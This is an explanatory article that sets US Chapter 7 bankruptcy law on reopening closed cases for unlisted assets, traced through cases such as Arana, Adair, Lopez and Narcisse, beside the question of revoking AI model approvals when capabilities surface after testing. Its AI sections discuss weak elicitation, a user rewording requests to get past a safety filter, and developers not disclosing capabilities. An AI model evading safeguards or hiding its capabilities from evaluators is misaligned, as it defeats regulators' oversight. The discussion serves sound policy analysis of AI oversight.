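# Reopening a closed bankruptcy for concealed assets, and revoking AI model approvals for undisclosed capabilities

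## How a bankruptcy case ends, and what an AI approval is

Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code sets out a court procedure for people and businesses that cannot pay their debts. The debtor gives up any property above a protected minimum, and a trustee sells it and divides the money among the creditors. An individual debtor then no longer has to pay most of their remaining debt. The case usually closes within a few months. Occasionally, an asset that the debtor never listed turns up afterwards, such as a bank account, a share in a house or a lawsuit. The court can then reopen the case and give the asset to the creditors, usually without reinstating the old debts.

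People who oversee artificial intelligence face a similar problem. A company or a government tests an AI model, decides that it is safe enough to release, and later learns that it can do something the tests never showed. Should the earlier decision be reopened too, and if so, what should change? Bankruptcy law has an answer for its own cases because it separates the discharge of the debtor from the closing of the case, though the two can look like one event.

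### One case, from petition to closing

Chapter 7 is the most common kind of bankruptcy. Debtors filed 335,898 Chapter 7 cases in fiscal year 2025 in the 88 federal districts that the U.S. Trustee Program covers, 64 percent of all bankruptcies there, according to the Program's *Annual Report of Significant Accomplishments, FY 2025* (2026). The Program, part of the Justice Department, appoints the private trustees who run the cases day to day. Little of the work happens in a courtroom. A typical Chapter 7 debtor never sees the judge unless someone raises an objection, according to the U.S. Courts' *Process*.

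Coralia and Fidel Arana's bankruptcy case in the Eastern District of New York took the usual course until it closed. They filed on October 15, 2005, two days before most of a major change to bankruptcy law took effect. Ms. Arana had heard on the news that this was the last chance. Judge Elizabeth Stong set out the history in her 2011 *Memorandum Decision on Motion to Reopen*, after the couple had come back to court.

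Filing the petition creates the estate, which is everything the debtor owned when the case began. The law defines the estate very broadly, so it includes even speculative lawsuits the debtor could bring against others. Once the petition is filed, only the trustee may pursue those lawsuits on the creditors' behalf.

The debtor must then file schedules, the sworn lists of property and debts. The *Chapter 7 Bankruptcy Timeline* from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California puts the deadline at day 14. The Aranas listed $7,000 worth of clothing, household goods and furnishings, and $112,862.83 in debts to thirty creditors, including a medical bill of about $37,000. They did not list a malpractice suit that their lawyers had filed against Mount Sinai Hospital nineteen days before the petition. In that suit they sought more than $1 million, alleging that the hospital had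 failed to treat an infection and that the infection had left Mr. Arana with partial paralysis and brain damage.

A debtor signs these papers under penalty of perjury, but the courts do not check the figures, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *2025 Report of Statistics* acknowledges. In that report, one consumer debtor's claim of more than $2 trillion in assets accounts for most of a 2,698 percent rise in the national total for the year. The U.S. Trustee Program pays outside firms to audit some debtors' filings, but it suspended the audits from May 2025 until early 2026 because money for them ran short, according to its *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2026). In most cases, the trustee is therefore the main check on the figures.

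The trustee questions the debtor under oath at the meeting of creditors, which now takes place by video. The Aranas attended theirs on December 15, 2005, with an interpreter and without a lawyer. A representative of the trustee asked whether they were suing anyone, and then whether they had a claim against anyone over an injury connected with Mr. Arana's illness. Both answered no to each question. Four days later the trustee reported that there was nothing to distribute to the thirty creditors. On April 20, 2006, about six months after the petition, the court granted the discharge and closed the case.

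Most Chapter 7 cases end this way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chapter 7 Asset Cases Closed Calendar Year 2025* lists 17,197 cases in which trustees had collected money to pay out. The Administrative Office counted 326,942 Chapter 7 consumer cases closed in the same year, excluding reopened ones. By these counts, about 5 percent of cases had assets and about 95 percent paid creditors nothing. The comparison is inexact because the Justice Department's count includes business cases and omits Alabama and North Carolina. However, the department's *Trustee Program's Report Tracks Asset Distributions in Chapter 7 Cases* also put the share with assets below 5 percent for cases closed from 1994 through 2000. Even when trustees do find assets, the amount is usually modest, and half of the 2025 asset cases brought in less than $6,000.

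Trustees' pay fits this pattern. The fee for a case without assets was $60 from 1994 until February 2026, when Congress doubled it to $120. Senators had complained about the $60 fee in the U.S. Congress' *Bankruptcy Administration Improvement Act of 2025* (2025). In cases with assets, the median trustee's fee in 2025 was $1,250. Trustees therefore have much more reason to investigate when a debtor's filings suggest there is money to find, and the Aranas' schedules gave no sign of a million-dollar lawsuit.

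### Discharge and closing

Discharging a debtor and closing the case do different things, though the Aranas' judge did both in a single order.

A discharge ends the debtor's personal liability for most debts from before the bankruptcy and, according to the U.S. Courts' *Discharge in Bankruptcy*, permanently forbids creditors to collect them. A creditor who sues over a discharged debt, or even phones the debtor to ask for payment, violates a court order. A discharge mostly does not cover taxes, child support and student loans. It also leaves valid claims on particular property in place, so a mortgage lender can still take the house of a debtor who stops paying.

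The court closes a bankruptcy case when the trustee has finished with the estate, either by selling what was worth selling or by reporting that there was nothing to sell. Property that the debtor listed and the trustee left unsold then goes back to the debtor, but property that the debtor never listed does not.

Discharge and closing are separate events. The U.S. Courts' *Order of Discharge* (2015) states that the order "does not close or dismiss the case" and does not determine how much, if anything, the trustee will pay creditors. In the California court's timeline, the discharge comes about 80 to 100 days after the petition is filed, which is 60 days after the first date set for the creditors' meeting. The case can't close until the trustee has finished. That happens quickly when there are no assets, which is why half of all Chapter 7 consumer cases that closed in 2025 did so within 109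 days of filing. If there is a building to sell or a lawsuit to fight, the debtor can receive the discharge long before the trustee finishes.

A court can also close a case without granting a discharge. Nolo's *Reopening a Bankruptcy Case*, a guide for laypeople, warns that this may happen if the debtor never files the certificate for a compulsory credit counselling course. The trustee's work is then over, but the debtor still owes all the debts.

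The Aranas' later history shows why the difference matters. In 2010 Mount Sinai asked the state court to dismiss the malpractice suit because the couple had not disclosed it in their bankruptcy. The couple applied to reopen the old case, and in 2011 Stong agreed. A trustee could now take over the suit and offer the thirty creditors a share of anything it brought in, perhaps enough to pay them in full. But the 2006 discharge still stood, so the creditors could not go after Ms. Arana's wages, which she had filed for bankruptcy to protect. To revoke a discharge, someone has to make a separate request and prove something much worse than an incomplete list of assets, such as fraud.

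So the court undid only one part of the result, the report that there was nothing to distribute, and left the debtors' discharge in place. If the law had treated discharge and closing as one event, Stong would have had to choose between leaving the creditors with nothing and putting the Aranas back in debt for a mistake she found to be innocent.

### What could play the part of the closed case

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its abilities from large amounts of data. Nobody programs those abilities individually, so even the developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. At some point the testing stops and somebody decides that the model may be released to users. That decision is the counterpart of closing a bankruptcy case, but different parties can make it.

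An AI approval is a decision by a public body that permits the release of a model, either formally or in practice. Formal approval works like a licence for a medicine. The developer submits a file, a regulator with legal powers examines it, and release is unlawful until the regulator agrees. Such licences are far rarer for AI models than for medicines or aircraft. In an informal clearance, government experts test a model before its launch and officials tell the company they have no objection. The company may have no legal duty to wait for that message, but if it sells to the government or fears new regulation, it may well wait anyway.

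Or the decision may be a sign-off, in which the developer or an outside assessor it has hired, rather than a public body, concludes that the model is safe enough to release.

These differences matter when someone wants to revisit the decision. The Aranas' case had a court to return to, a dated order, a transcript of their sworn testimony and a section of the Bankruptcy Code that allows closed cases to be reopened. A formal approval could have all of that. An informal clearance might amount to a meeting and a telephone call, which would make it hard to say what would be reopened or to show from a record that the developer had left something out. A developer can revisit its own sign-off whenever it likes, but an outsider who learns of a problem may have no way to make it do so.

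A capability is something a model can do, whether or not its tests showed it. One example is finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software and writing a program to exploit it. A capability resembles an asset in the estate because it exists whether or not anyone has listed it.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the best performance a model is capable of. Suppose one tester describes the bank's software to a model in a chat window, asks once for a flaw and gets a useless answer. Another tester gives the same model a copy of the software, a computer to run it on and 200 attempts, and the model breaks in on the 140th. The model had the same capability in both tests. A report that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it, just as the trustee's report in the Arana case was only as reliable as the questions at the meeting and the couple's understanding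 of them. But the Aranas at least knew that Mr. Arana was ill and had spoken to a lawyer, whereas a developer can fill in every form honestly without knowing what the 200-attempt test would have shown.

A safeguard limits what users can get from a model. For example, a filter might recognise requests for programs that break into computers and block the answers. The model can still write those programs, so a user who finds a wording that gets past the filter has exposed a weak safeguard, not a new capability. If the developer told the regulator about the capability from the start, nothing was missing from its disclosure, and the complaint is that the safeguard failed.

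### What a later discovery could undo

A regulator might approve a model in March after finding that it cannot break into well-defended computer systems. In June, independent researchers using better elicitation might get it to do so. The March decision would have at least three parts, and each could be overturned without the others.

The approval contained a finding that the model lacked the capability. Undoing that finding means testing the model again and correcting the record. The model might stay available in the meantime if its safeguards seemed strong enough to handle what the researchers had found. The equivalent finding in a bankruptcy is the trustee's report that there is nothing to distribute, and that is the part an ordinary reopening overturns.

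The approval also gave permission to release the model. Withdrawing that permission takes the model away from its users, including everyone who had built a product on it and had no part in the testing. Bankruptcy has only a loose parallel, in that the debtor is free after the case closes to use or sell whatever came back from the estate.

The approval may also have protected the developer, if the law provides that a company cannot be fined for releasing a model that was approved. This protection is the closest equivalent to the bankruptcy discharge. Removing it would expose the company to punishment for what it did in March without making the model any safer in June. Whether that is fair depends heavily on what the company knew and what it told the regulator.

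"Revoking the approval" could mean undoing the finding, the permission to release, or the developer's protection from penalties, and people who argue for or against it do not always mean the same one. Anyone proposing revocation should therefore specify which of these to undo when a capability comes to light after a model has been approved.

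## What closing a case covers: listed, unlisted and undervalued assets

The Aranas' creditors could still benefit from the malpractice suit five years after the bankruptcy case closed because the couple had never listed it. If they had listed it and the trustee had decided it was not worth pursuing, the creditors would almost certainly have lost it for good. Sections 541, 521 and 554 of the Bankruptcy Code produce this result.

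### What the debtor must list

Under section 541, the estate includes, with a few exceptions, "all legal or equitable interests of the debtor in property" on the day the case begins, including lawsuits, as Judge Katharine Samson (2023) explained in a Mississippi case in *Opinion and Order Denying Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Section 521 requires the debtor to file a schedule of assets and liabilities, cooperate with the trustee, and hand over the property and any records about it, according to govinfo's *Title 11*, the official text of the Code. Property enters the estate whether or not the debtor lists it, so a bank account the debtor forgot to list still belongs to the estate.

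Under section 554, a trustee can abandon property during the case if it is a burden or nearly worthless, but only after notice and the chance of a hearing. Doing that for every sofa and old car would cost more than most of them would fetch. So under section 554(c), property that the debtor scheduled and the trustee has not dealt with automatically goes back to the debtor when the case closes, unless the court orders otherwise. Under section 554(d), property that has not been dealt with or abandoned in either of these ways stays in the estate. The govinfo text of section 554 sets no time limit on this.

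### Three assets after closing

Suppose a debtor has a car, an injury claim against a bus company and a discrimination claim against a former employer. She lists the car at $4,000, its market value, and the claim against the bus company at $1,000, her honest guess. She leaves out the claim against the employer. The trustee sees nothing worth selling, and the court closes the case. A year later a witness comes forward, and the claim against the bus company turns out to be worth $200,000.

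The car belongs to the debtor, because she listed it and the trustee left it alone.

The claim against the bus company and the $200,000 are also hers. Section 554(c) depends on whether she scheduled the claim, not on whether her estimate was accurate. While the case was open, the trustee could have called her lawyer, investigated the accident and kept the claim for the creditors. The trustee gave it up instead, and that decision normally binds the creditors.

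The claim against the employer still belongs to the estate. Nobody is managing it, and the debtor may have forgotten it, but she has no right to settle it and keep the money. If the claim is discovered, the court can reopen the case and put a trustee in charge of the claim.

The debtor in *In re Wayne Wright* (2017) had one claim he had listed and another he had not, according to Justia's summary. After the case closed, his trustee came back to collect a $180,000 settlement. The Sixth Circuit's Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, a group of bankruptcy judges who hear appeals, held that the listed injury claim had returned to the debtor at closing because no court order had preserved it. The unlisted claim was still in the estate.

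A trustee who expects a listed claim to take years can avoid this problem by asking the court to reserve it when the case closes. *Reserving An Asset*, a web page by a Chapter 7 trustee, gives class actions and interests in trusts as examples.

The debtor's honesty does not affect who owns an unlisted claim. The same trustee describes people who probably did not know, when they filed for bankruptcy, that they had claims over pelvic mesh, a medical implant. Those claims belong to the estate because they already existed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the same result in an opinion on FindLaw, in a case where nobody accused the debtors of breaching their duty to list.

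### Why the undervalued claim is usually lost to creditors

Jeanie Adair's case closely resembles the claim against the bus company. Adair slipped on a broken brick at work and sued. When she filed for bankruptcy in 1996, she listed the suit, wrote that recovery was uncertain and entered $20,000 "for exemption purposes only". The trustee, Gilbert Vasquez, asked her injury lawyer about the suit. The lawyer replied that recovery was "speculative at best" because the other side denied liability, and invited him to call with questions. Vasquez asked nothing more and reported that there were no assets to distribute.

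The case closed on October 10, 1996. The first notice of a settlement reached the state court twenty-nine days later, and Adair eventually received about $430,000. Almost three years after the closing, Vasquez tried to get the money for Adair's creditors. Judge Perris (2000), writing for the Ninth Circuit's appellate panel in *Vasquez v. Adair (In Re Adair)*, upheld the bankruptcy court's refusal.

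Vasquez argued that the $20,000 figure and the lawyer's letter had misled him. Perris disagreed, because Adair had in effect said that the value was unknown, and her lawyer had called the recovery speculative, not worthless. Vasquez also argued that Adair should have kept him informed, and he suspected that a settlement offer had arrived before the case closed, but there was no evidence of when any offer came. The rules for ordinary civil lawsuits expressly require each side to update its earlier answers, but Perris found no such general duty in the bankruptcy rules. A debtor must correct a schedule that was wrong on the day of filing, but she need not report a later rise in the value of a properly listed asset unless the trustee asks. Vasquez could have asked for updates, questioned Adair under oath or adjourned the creditors' meeting until he had satisfactory answers.

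Under this rule, creditors lose money when a trustee guesses an asset's value too low, and a trustee paid the $60 fee may have had little reason to guess more carefully. But if a trustee could change his mind years later, a debtor who won a listed lawsuit could never safely spend the money.

The same rule applies to houses. Some trustees in Michigan closed cases without selling the debtor's home because prices were falling and bids at foreclosure sales were low, then found that a sale would have left money for creditors. *Bankruptcy Court Rejects Chapter 7 Trustee's Efforts to Revoke Abandonment of Property* describes a trustee who made this mistake and, in 2010, failed to get the house back.

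Perris acknowledged that a New Jersey bankruptcy court had been less strict, taking back a lawsuit on similar facts, and that a higher court had upheld the decision. She treated the question as a matter for the individual judge's discretion, so a listed asset is usually, but not always, safe after closing.

### How specific a listing must be

Because so much depends on whether an asset was listed, people dispute what counts as listing it. The objection often comes from the defendant in the debtor's lawsuit, who hopes the debtor will lose the right to pursue the case.

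M&T Bank made this argument against Jerry and Kathleen Pinks in South Carolina. The couple's 2012 schedules listed a "Potential UCC Notice Claim Against M&T Bank" of "unknown" value. (The UCC is the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of state commercial law.) At the creditors' meeting, the trustee asked whether they could sue anyone for money, and they said no. Their lawyer interrupted to mention the claim, which he thought was worth under $5,000 and would have to be set against the $39,000 they owed the bank. The trustee immediately declared that the case had no assets.

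In March 2013 Mr. Pinks sued the bank for $70,144.20. The lawyer later explained that he had calculated his estimate by subtracting the debt to the bank and the legal fees from the full damages. The trustee said she had not understood the figure that way. The bank asked the court to reopen the case and give the claim to the trustee.

The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina, in *In re Pinks* (2015), refused to reopen the case. It reasoned that lawsuits are hard to value, so "unknown" was an acceptable entry, and that the trustee had heard enough to ask more questions if she wanted to. The judge also doubted that creditors would gain much, since a trustee would have to hire lawyers and could not lead the class action Mr. Pinks was considering. The bank's long delay, a factor in any motion to reopen, also counted against it.

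Samson reached the same result in her Mississippi case, where the debtors had disclosed less. Steven and Patricia Todd were in Chapter 13, in which debtors repay part of what they owe under a plan, but the rule on abandonment is the same. They listed a possible medical malpractice case, named their lawyers and gave its value as "unknown". Nearly two years later, different lawyers filed the suit, which sought more than $124,000. The Todds amended one of their schedules in 2019 but repeated the old entry without mentioning the suit. The trustee did not learn of the suit until 2023, after the bankruptcy case had closed. He then claimed everything above the $20,000 that the Todds had marked as protected. Samson held that the estate was due nothing. Quoting a leading treatise, she wrote that the purpose of a schedule is to give people enough information to decide whether to look further, and that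 the Todds had done so.

She contrasted their case with one in Texas, where a debtor had also listed a "potential" claim of "unknown" value. That claim was under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. The debtor's draft complaint sought more than $12 billion. At the creditors' meeting, his lawyer described the claim as "really not a claim that you have", and the debtor agreed. The Fifth Circuit found this disclosure inadequate. The trustee could therefore take over the claim even though he learned of it only after the bankruptcy closed, according to 600camp's *Bankruptcy disclosure of debtors' potential (although losing) FCA claim* (2014). The creditors gained nothing, however, because the court also upheld the claim's dismissal.

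Listing an asset's value as "unknown" was therefore sufficient for the Pinkses and the Todds, but not for a man who had a draft complaint for $12 billion and let his lawyer discourage the trustee from pursuing the claim.

Chasen Stanley's case in California raised a harder problem, because he had listed a business but not his legal claims over it. In 2018, after his case had closed once, he reopened it to correct his schedules, adding an interest in the Jason Lilly Association, a cannabis business, which he valued at $0.00. The case closed again. In 2020 he sued the association's members for forcing him out. The state court found that he had held a 25 percent stake and had been forced out before he filed the corrected schedules. In a June 2018 email, his lawyer had proposed that the association could sell for more than $5 million.

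Stanley wanted the bankruptcy court to rule that his claims over the ouster had already gone back to him. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, in *Memorandum of Decision Granting Motion to Reopen* (2022), reopened the case but postponed that ruling until a trustee had investigated. It also did not decide whether the claims had ever belonged to the estate. Stanley's position looks weak on the facts the court set out, because the schedules have a separate line for claims against other people and he had listed nothing there about the association.

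A debtor can also list only part of an asset. In her 2011 bankruptcy, Hannah Woldeyohannes scheduled a 25 percent interest in a company called A to Zee, but her trustee's final report noted that tax returns suggested she owned between 50 and 100 percent. In August 2025, more than ten years after the case closed, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Connecticut reopened it so that a trustee could find out whether the rest was still in the estate (*Memorandum of Decision and Order Reopening Case for a Limited Purpose*). Closing the case had not returned any unlisted share to her, even though the earlier trustee suspected there was one, because only scheduled property goes back automatically.

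Some courts treat an asset as listed only if it appears in the debtor's schedules. In the Ninth Circuit's *Stevens v Whitmore* (2021), the debtors had disclosed a lawsuit in their statement of financial affairs, another form that section 521 requires, but not in a schedule. The court held that closing the case had not returned the lawsuit to them, and the settlement money went to the estate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, however, accepted a listing in any filing that section 521(a) requires. The Ninth Circuit's reading is easy to apply and follows the wording of section 554(c). But the debtors' choice of form does not seem to have harmed the creditors in *Stevens*, since anyone who read the whole filing would have found the lawsuit.

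### When courts undo an abandonment

A listed asset can still return to the estate if false or incomplete information misled the trustee. In *Pinks*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina discussed a 2003 California case in which a debtor named Gonzalez valued only her own share of real estate she held jointly with her spouse. Both the value and the share were wrong when she filed, and the trustee relied on them when he gave up the property. The California court reopened the case and took the property back for the creditors.

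Adair's $20,000 figure was off by many more dollars than Gonzalez's. But the value of Adair's suit became clear only through later events, whereas Gonzalez's figure was wrong on the day she signed. So if the debtor with the claim against the bus company already had a $150,000 offer when she wrote down $1,000, her creditors would have a good argument for getting the claim back.

Reopening a case for one asset does not bring the others back into the bankruptcy estate. In a case called *In re Smith*, summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, a trustee returned to claim a lawsuit the debtor had not listed and also tried to recover real estate that had gone back to the debtor. The court let the debtor keep the real estate.

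### A missed deadline and a baseless exemption

A trustee can also lose an asset through a mistake about the law. Debtors may keep certain property, up to statutory limits, by claiming it as exempt. Emily Davis filed for bankruptcy in 1984 while she was suing her employer, Trans World Airlines, for race and sex discrimination. She listed the expected proceeds of the suit, gave their value as "unknown" and claimed all of them as exempt, although the law allowed her to exempt only a small part.

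The trustee, Robert Taylor, had 30 days after the creditors' meeting to object. Davis's lawyers told him that she might win $90,000, and later that they hoped to settle for $110,000. Taylor thought the suit might be a "nullity" and let the deadline pass. The airline settled for $110,000. Taylor then asked the bankruptcy court to make Davis's lawyers hand over money they had received from the settlement. About $23,000 would have paid her unpaid creditors in full.

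In *Taylor v. Freeland & Kronz* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Taylor by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that deadlines can have unwelcome results but that "they prompt parties to act and they produce finality". Taylor had warned that debtors would claim everything as exempt and hope nobody noticed. Thomas replied that dishonest filings already carried penalties, and that Congress could add a good-faith requirement if those were not enough. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, would have let courts extend the deadline for fairness, as they do in other areas of law.

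The Supreme Court later narrowed the ruling's effect in *Schwab v. Reilly* (2010). Under that decision, a missed deadline bars challenges only to what the debtor actually claimed, according to Alper Law's *Taylor v. Freeland & Kronz Case Analysis*. Davis had claimed the whole amount of the lawsuit, but a debtor who exempts only $5,000 keeps $5,000, and the trustee can still collect the rest while the case is open.

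Closing a bankruptcy case generally covers the assets the debtor disclosed, including any the trustee misjudged, but not those the debtor left out. An AI approval that worked the same way would protect a developer that reported a capability the regulator then underestimated. It would not cover a capability missing from the file, much as some permits in other industries do not cover features the applicant failed to disclose. That would hold even if the developer did not know about the capability, just as a claim the debtor never knew about stays in the estate.

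## The motion to reopen: who can ask, what they must show, how late

When a Chapter 7 case closes, the trustee's job normally ends. An asset the debtor never listed still belongs to the estate, but nobody has authority to sell it or sue over it. Section 350(b) of the Bankruptcy Code allows the court that closed the case to reopen it "to administer assets, to accord relief to the debtor, or for other cause". The Code does not define "other cause", which leaves judges a good deal of discretion.

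The practical purpose of reopening a case is to put a trustee back in charge, as Judge Klein pointed out, concurring with Judge Montali, in *In re Lopez* (Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, 2002).

### Who can ask

Under Bankruptcy Rule 5010, the debtor or "another party in interest" may move to reopen a closed case, according to CustomsMobile's *Rule 5010. Reopening a Case*. Neither the Code nor the rules define a party in interest for Chapter 7, but creditors qualify, and most courts seem to include the former trustee.

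Albert Togut was the trustee for Heriberto Velez, whose New York bankruptcy case closed in June 2019. Velez's injury lawyer then told Togut about a lawsuit missing from the schedules, and by August Togut had moved to reopen the case. In *In re Velez*, Judge Glenn agreed that a former trustee could make this motion, though he acknowledged that a California court had held the opposite. He also cancelled Velez's discharge, as if that followed automatically from reopening. He cited no authority for doing so, and the discharge stood in the other decisions described here.

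More often the debtor asks, as the Aranas did after Mount Sinai tried to have their suit dismissed. Only a trustee can take over and continue such a suit, so the person who left the asset out often has a strong reason to tell the court about it, even if only after being caught. An AI developer that failed to report a capability would rarely have such a reason, because it could lose the right to sell the model if the approval were reopened. A similar procedure for AI would therefore depend much more on requests from other people.

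The objector is usually the defendant in the debtor's lawsuit. Courts disagree about whether a defendant has any right to be heard, because it is neither a creditor nor the debtor. In 2013 Judge Lord, in *In re Narcisse*, let New York City object, reasoning that the city might owe money to the estate. Montali doubted that a defendant should have this right, because the debtor's omission had misled the bankruptcy court, not the defendant, and a chance to escape the lawsuit would be a windfall.

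The formalities vary by district. *Rule 5010-1 Reopening Cases*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, requires the person asking to give 21 days' notice to the debtor, the trustee and everyone else with an interest, and to explain why the case needs a trustee. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania lets a trustee put off paying the filing fee until it is clear what assets exist, which is sensible because the estate usually has no money when the trustee asks.

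### What they must show

The person asking must show cause for reopening, but the burden is fairly light when there may be an asset for creditors. Montali wrote that a court has a duty to reopen when there is prima facie proof (evidence that is sufficient unless rebutted) that a trustee has not finished with the estate. The judge may refuse if a substantial recovery is too unlikely to justify the effort. But the hearing should not become a trial of the debtor's lawsuit, because it is the new trustee's job to find out what the lawsuit is worth.

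Some requests fail because creditors could gain nothing. In a Georgia case that Montali discussed, the debtor admitted that the amount he could exempt was larger than the claim's entire value. In *Ross*, a trustee wanted the settlement of an injury claim, but the debtor was injured only after the bankruptcy began. The claim had therefore never belonged to the estate, according to *Undisclosed or Unknown Pre-Petition Assets*, a chapter in a guide for lawyers.

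Some courts describe a stricter test. The note on the repeal of *Rule 5010-1* (2024), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota, quotes an earlier decision that a court should reopen a case "only where there is a compelling reason". A motion based on a valuable lawsuit, with creditors still unpaid, would probably meet either test, but one based on a doubtful claim might have a better chance in California than in Minnesota.

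The bankruptcy judge has discretion over whether to reopen the case, and a higher court will reverse the decision only if the judge misread the law or clearly misjudged the facts, as happened in *Lopez*.

Yolanda Lopez and her husband signed their bankruptcy papers in September 1998 with help from a man who was not a lawyer. In December she told him she wanted to take legal action over sexual harassment at work, and he referred her to an attorney. The bankruptcy petition reached the court in March 1999, still without the harassment claim in its schedules. Nineteen days later she sued her employer, Specialty Restaurants Corporation. The trustee reported no assets, and the case closed in June.

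In January 2001 the company said it would ask the state court to end Lopez's suit because she had hidden it from the bankruptcy court. She asked to reopen her bankruptcy case so that a trustee could take over the claim. The bankruptcy judge refused. He thought it was too late to revoke her discharge, so he could not see how creditors would benefit. He also did not believe she had forgotten the claim.

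Montali's panel reversed him on both points. The discharge protected Lopez herself, but it did not stop the estate from paying her old debts out of its own property, so it did not matter whether anyone could still revoke the discharge. The panel also assumed that she had left the claim out on purpose and held that this was still not enough to keep the case closed. Montali wrote that refusing to reopen it "would risk harming creditors in an attempt to punish a former debtor". By Lopez's own account, she owed less than $6,000 and the claim was worth at least $70,000, so the creditors stood to recover everything if the case was reopened and would otherwise get nothing.

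The panel held that a debtor's bad faith cannot by itself defeat the motion when a trustee could reasonably conclude that creditors might benefit. It did not decide whether bad faith is relevant at all.

Judges in New York weigh the debtor's honesty more openly. In *In re Arana*, Judge Stong considered the benefit to creditors, the benefit to the debtors and the prejudice to Mount Sinai, and gave the most weight to the benefit to creditors. Mount Sinai argued that after nearly five years many of the thirty creditors might have moved, closed or lost their records. Stong replied that this can happen whenever an asset turns up late, and that a trustee's inability to find some creditors would be no reason to deny money to the others.

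The Aranas would benefit because the malpractice suit could go ahead, with any surplus going to them. Mount Sinai would have to defend the suit at trial, but Stong did not regard that as legal prejudice, since any defendant in a valid lawsuit has to do the same. The hospital had also waited almost four years to ask for a dismissal after learning of the bankruptcy when Ms. Arana testified in November 2006.

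Stong held a hearing on whether the Aranas had acted honestly and found that they had. Six years later, in *In re Dicks*, Judge Craig of the same district reopened a case without hearing testimony about the debtor's motives. Errol Dicks had been suing over a 2010 car accident for almost five years when he filed for bankruptcy, and he stated in his schedules that he had no claims against anyone. In 2017 he and his trustee jointly asked to reopen the case. The trustee valued the accident claim at $75,000 to $100,000, against debts of $32,933. Craig decided that the possible benefit to creditors would justify reopening the case even if Dicks had lied.

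Craig's approach seems better where creditors have something to gain. A hearing on the debtor's state of mind costs money and delays the trustee. The debtor's state of mind matters mainly for deciding what the debtor should receive at the end, and a court can decide that later.

### How late

Neither section 350(b) nor Rule 5010 sets a deadline. Bankruptcy courts do apply a one-year limit to some requests to set aside a judgment, but Counsel Stack's *Rule 9024* expressly exempts motions to reopen. (The exemption does not help a debtor whose case the court dismissed, for example because she never filed her schedules. As Craig explained, a dismissed case is not a closed one, and reviving it means meeting the stricter test for setting aside a judgment.)

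Delay can still defeat a motion through laches, the doctrine that people lose a right if they wait unreasonably long to use it and the wait harms the other side. The Senate report on section 350, which CustomsMobile reproduces, mentions laches as a possible bar. Time alone does not count as harm, but many courts require a stronger reason for reopening the longer a case has been closed.

Wildy Narcisse asked to reopen his bankruptcy case about fifteen years after it closed. He said that a New York City police vehicle hit him while he was walking in a parade in September 1995 and left him with a brain injury. He filed for bankruptcy in November 1996, owing $8,847.16, and did not list his claim against the city in his schedules. The bankruptcy case closed in June 1997. His injury lawsuit did not reach trial until February 2012, when the city discovered the bankruptcy and asked the state court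 to dismiss the suit. He asked to reopen the bankruptcy case the following month.

Lord accepted that such a long gap called for a compelling reason, but she found one and reopened the case. A psychologist the city had hired in 1997 testified that Narcisse had not been capable of planning a deception. Narcisse would also have been risking a $1 million claim to avoid paying $8,847.16, less than 1 percent of that amount. The city could not point to any evidence it had lost through the delay, and it would have had to defend the lawsuit all those years whether Narcisse or a trustee was running it.

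In *In re Lowery*, an earlier debtor in the same district, who was also suing the city over an injury, failed to get her case reopened after only eight years. The court found that she had not acted in good faith. Her debts were by then ten to fourteen years old, and the court saw "no real benefit" for anyone but her, as Craig recounted. *Lowery* is hard to reconcile fully with *Lopez*. Old creditors can still file claims if a trustee writes to them, and the *Lowery* court guessed that they would not bother, while Stong would have let the trustee write and see whether they did.

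James Redmond's case illustrates prejudice from delay, although it concerned a mortgage and not a hidden asset. Redmond filed for Chapter 13 bankruptcy in Illinois in 1996 after defaulting on his home loan. A court order required him to pay off the balance on April 1, 1998. He asked his bank how much he owed, disputed the figure, failed to refinance and defaulted again. The bank sued to foreclose in state court, and his bankruptcy case closed in May 2001.

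On June 30, 2005, less than three weeks before the foreclosure trial, Redmond asked to reopen the bankruptcy case, arguing that the bank's charges violated the bankruptcy court's orders. The judge refused, and refused again in 2006 when Redmond returned with a request for penalties against the bank. In 2010 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, upheld the second refusal in *Redmond v. Fifth Third Bank* (FindLaw).

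The court gave three reasons. First, Redmond had waited too long. He had disputed the charges since 1998 and could have raised the dispute then, and the timing suggested that he was trying to stall the foreclosure. The bank had spent seven years paying for litigation, the original bankruptcy judge had retired, and the records had gone to an archive. Second, the state court could also decide how much he owed. Third, his arguments were wrong, because a bank that answers a borrower's question about his balance is not trying to collect the debt.

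What the person asking knew and what the delay cost the other side mattered more than the number of years. Four years was too long for Redmond, but fifteen was not too long for Narcisse. In an earlier case that the Seventh Circuit relied on, even two years was too long, because the debtor had known about the problem for five months while the other side ran up costs in a foreclosure. Redmond also had nothing to offer creditors, which removed the usual argument for overlooking a delay. In 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois was still quoting *Redmond* on how broad a judge's discretion is.

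A court can also grant part of a late request. In February 2025, Alyssa Peterson, a creditor of Hannah Woldeyohannes, asked to reopen Woldeyohannes's bankruptcy case, which had closed in 2014 with part of the company A to Zee unlisted. Peterson wanted to buy the unlisted share. She also filed a complaint of nearly 100 pages accusing the debtor, her relatives and her former lawyers of fraud and racketeering. In *In re Woldeyohannes*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Connecticut held that Peterson faced a high burden after more than ten years and met it on only one point, the doubt over the unlisted share. The judge gave a new trustee until October 31, 2025 to report on the share, and disregarded the complaint. An order like this doesn't decide anyone's rights, so the debtor generally can't appeal it immediately.

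It is unclear how often judges grant or refuse such requests. The federal courts' regular caseload table, which FlaglerLive's *bankruptcy filings* reproduces in part, counts cases commenced, terminated and pending. There appears to be no published annual count of reopened cases. Written opinions are a poor guide to the total, since a judge has little reason to write one when nobody objects.

### The new trustee and the money

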